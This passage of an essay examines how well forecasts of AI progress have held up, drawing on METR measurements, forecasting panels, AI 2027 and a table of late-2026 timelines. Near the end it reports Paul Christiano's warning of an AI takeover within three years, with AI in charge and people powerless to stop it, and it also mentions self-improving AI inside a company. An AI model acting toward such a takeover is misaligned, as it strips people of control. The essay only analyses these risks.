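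Overall, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between people's accuracy on these questions and their views about long-term risks, so a good record of forecasting benchmarks is little help in deciding whom to believe about 2050.

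Later forecasts were often too slow as well. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. In April and May 2026, panels of experts and superforecasters expected this time to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. It was already above three hours when the survey closed.

Todd forecast in August 2025 that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He thinks he misread the early scores. On the curve AI was following, going from 2% to 4% was as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings.

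### Has the error changed sign?

Market forecasts in the 1990s were too early, and many forecasts after 2012 were too late. Revenue forecasts give the closest comparison. In 1991 Stewart predicted that neural network sales would reach $1 billion about five years earlier than they did. More recently, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but according to Todd they had reached $100 billion by July. Forecasts of AI progress in Go and mathematics were also too late.

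There are plenty of exceptions. Vapnik and Geman were too pessimistic about neural networks in the 1990s, and some of the most prominent forecasts after 2012 were too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions. Four of the five it has settled were wrong, including Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The correct one was about the Olympiad gold medal. Eleven prominent predictions aren't a fair sample, but they show that some forecasters were still optimistic.

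Some forecasts were about right. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its survey's combined forecast for 2025 was roughly correct on benchmarks and too low on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research.

Forecasts that people can already score also give a distorted picture. In December 2026 nobody can show that a forecast for 2054 is too early, but it will prove too late if the event happens before then. A forecast that looks one year ahead can be at most one year too late, but it can be decades too early. Surveys of researchers mostly produce long forecasts and company leaders often make short ones, so the surveys will tend to look too pessimistic and the leaders too optimistic, whether or not either group is biased. Todd's rule of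 thumb is that events company leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months.

The shift from forecasts that were too early to forecasts that were too late is partly real, since the Go and mathematics results came years before careful people expected them. But it would be a poor basis for correcting new forecasts, because someone who had learned from the 1990s to add five years to every predicted date would have been even further off on Go.

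*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes very fast progress through 2027. It has already looked both too fast and too slow. In February, two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to about 75%. By November, the project thought that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

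### Inventing a capability and using it

Neural networks took about 27 years to get from the first commercial systems to mass use inside products. For most of that time, they couldn't do what phones now use them for, because computing power and data were lacking. Once they could recognise speech and images well, it took about three years to put them into products that most people in rich countries used. The 27-year delay is therefore a poor guide to how quickly people will adopt a new AI capability that works, and an even poorer guide to when researchers will invent the next one.

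Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that wide use of AI will take decades. They distinguish progress in methods from the products built on those methods and from adoption by people and organisations. They think adoption is slow because firms have to reorganise their work and people are rightly cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades.

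Much of the recent evidence fits this view. Most American firms still reported no use of AI in late 2026. Todd, who thinks most people underestimated AI, agrees that it has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, as he and most other forecasters expected.

But adoption has also been faster than expected. Most forecasters thought that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. If that share doubled every year, it would pass half during 2029, but if it grew by two percentage points a year, it would take until about 2048. The 2025 figure is consistent with both, so the dispute is about whether adoption compounds or firms' reorganisation slows it.

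AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, without having to persuade customers or regulators. METR estimated in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level, so that ten years of progress at the old pace would take about six years.

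Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about hospitals and factories, because faster research would not by itself make them change faster. But their argument is less reassuring about dangers that don't depend on wide use. A system that could improve itself inside one company might become extremely capable while most firms were still deciding whether to buy an earlier version.

### Forecasts in late 2026

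Forecasts in late 2026 ranged from months to decades, partly because people had different events in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes the time until a capable system exists, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until humans can no longer change the outcome. The table uses two terms from the AI Futures Project. AI reaches the "superhuman AI researcher" level when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

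| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2026 | superintelligence | about 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
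| Kurzweil | a computer passes the Turing test | by 2029 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI | median 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI | median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The panel forecasts come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost, and it requires most of the panel to agree that such a system exists. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of this before 2100. Combined with the median date of 2050, this gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s.

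The panel answered before OpenAI published its solution to the fluid flow problem and before METR's report. Superforecasters had already changed their views greatly. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in the 2022 tournament they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The definitions and participants differ, but that can hardly explain the whole change.

Kurzweil has barely changed his forecast. In September 2026 he still held to about 2029, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a report by the Hungarian news site ma.hu. His date once seemed extreme, but it now falls between those of the AI Futures Project and the panels. He was nearly right about neural networks' share of computing, which is some evidence in his favour, but volunteers judged most of his other forecasts for 2019 false. Whether he proves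 right will also depend on the rules of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation. Neural networks met different definitions of "wide use" decades apart, and the date when a computer passes for human could also vary with the definition unless people agree on the rules in advance.

The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on how fast a recent trend is growing, as Stewart's did in 1991. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Kokotajlo now thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every 5.5. At the faster rate, a tenfold increase takes about 13 months instead of 18. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that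 their dates had become only slightly earlier.

METR's estimate came three months later. Even the most aggressive version of the project's August model had given less than a 4% chance that research would be speeding up this much by November. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They deserve credit for publishing a model that could be proved wrong so clearly. But a forecast that changes this much after one measurement could change again after the next, and METR's range of 1.3 to three times is wide enough to allow very different dates. The record of the 1990s is a reason to distrust a growth rate estimated over a short period, though it doesn't show whether this one is too high or too low.

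Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training language models with human feedback, gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge and that people who wanted to stop them would be powerless. In a podcast interview a few days later, he put the risk over the following year nearer to 10% than to 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

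Nothing in the history of neural networks or genetic algorithms resembles an AI takeover, so that history can't be used to estimate how often warnings of one come true. It does include cases where experienced people dismissed something a few years before it happened, and others where enthusiasts waited decades for something that never came.

Christiano's forecast of superintelligence will be easier to check, but we would learn more if superintelligence arrived than if it didn't. Suppose companies don't slow down, and a sceptic puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at 1%. If it arrives by November 2027, the result will favour Christiano over the sceptic by 33 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour the sceptic by only about 1.5 to 1, because Christiano also thought it probably wouldn't arrive by then.
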